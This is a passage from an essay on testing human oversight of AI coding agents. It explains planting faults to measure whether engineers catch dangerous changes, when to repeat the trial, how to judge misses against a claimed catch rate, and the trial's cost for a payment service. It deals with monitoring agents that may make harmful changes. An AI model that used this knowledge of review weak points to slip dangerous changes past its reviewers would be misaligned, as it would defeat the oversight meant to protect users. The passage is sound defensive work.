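- An engineer misses a real dangerous change, or catches one of a kind that the trial did not include.
- A year has passed since the last trial.

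A better model belongs on the list because it makes dangerous changes rarer, which strengthens the prevalence effect. Accuracy scores are also a poor guide to how much checking a model needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

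A single miss is consistent with a claimed catch rate of 90 percent, which allows for one miss in ten. But if engineers miss two of the first three real dangerous changes, the company should withdraw the credit at once, because the chance of two or more misses in three is below 3 percent at a true catch rate of 90 percent.

### Whether the trial is worth the cost

Such a trial could save more time than it takes, which may answer companies that object to the expense. For the payment service, preparing each of the 61 faults would take roughly four hours and an engineer's review 15 minutes, or about 260 hours in total. If the engineers catch only half of the dangerous changes when the safety case assumes 90 percent, the company will suffer five harmful changes a year instead of one. If the trial leads the company to fix this and prevent the other four, it will save more time than it took within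 a year as long as each incident takes more than 65 hours to clean up. An outage of a payment service could easily cost the company more than 65 hours of work would. This estimate excludes the work of finding faults that pass the automated check, which could multiply the preparation time.

The worst safeguards usually fail a trial soonest. The payment company's trial allows two misses, so it can stop at the third. If engineers catch only half the faults, the third miss comes after six planted faults on average. The company has to run the whole trial only if its engineers are doing well.

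The objection is stronger for a small business with few engineers, or for a claim of 99.9 percent, which would take thousands of faults to test. But a company needs the trial only if its safety case relies on its reviewers. Otherwise, it can keep them for other reasons, assume in the safety case that they catch nothing, and restrict the agent until the remaining risk is acceptable without them.
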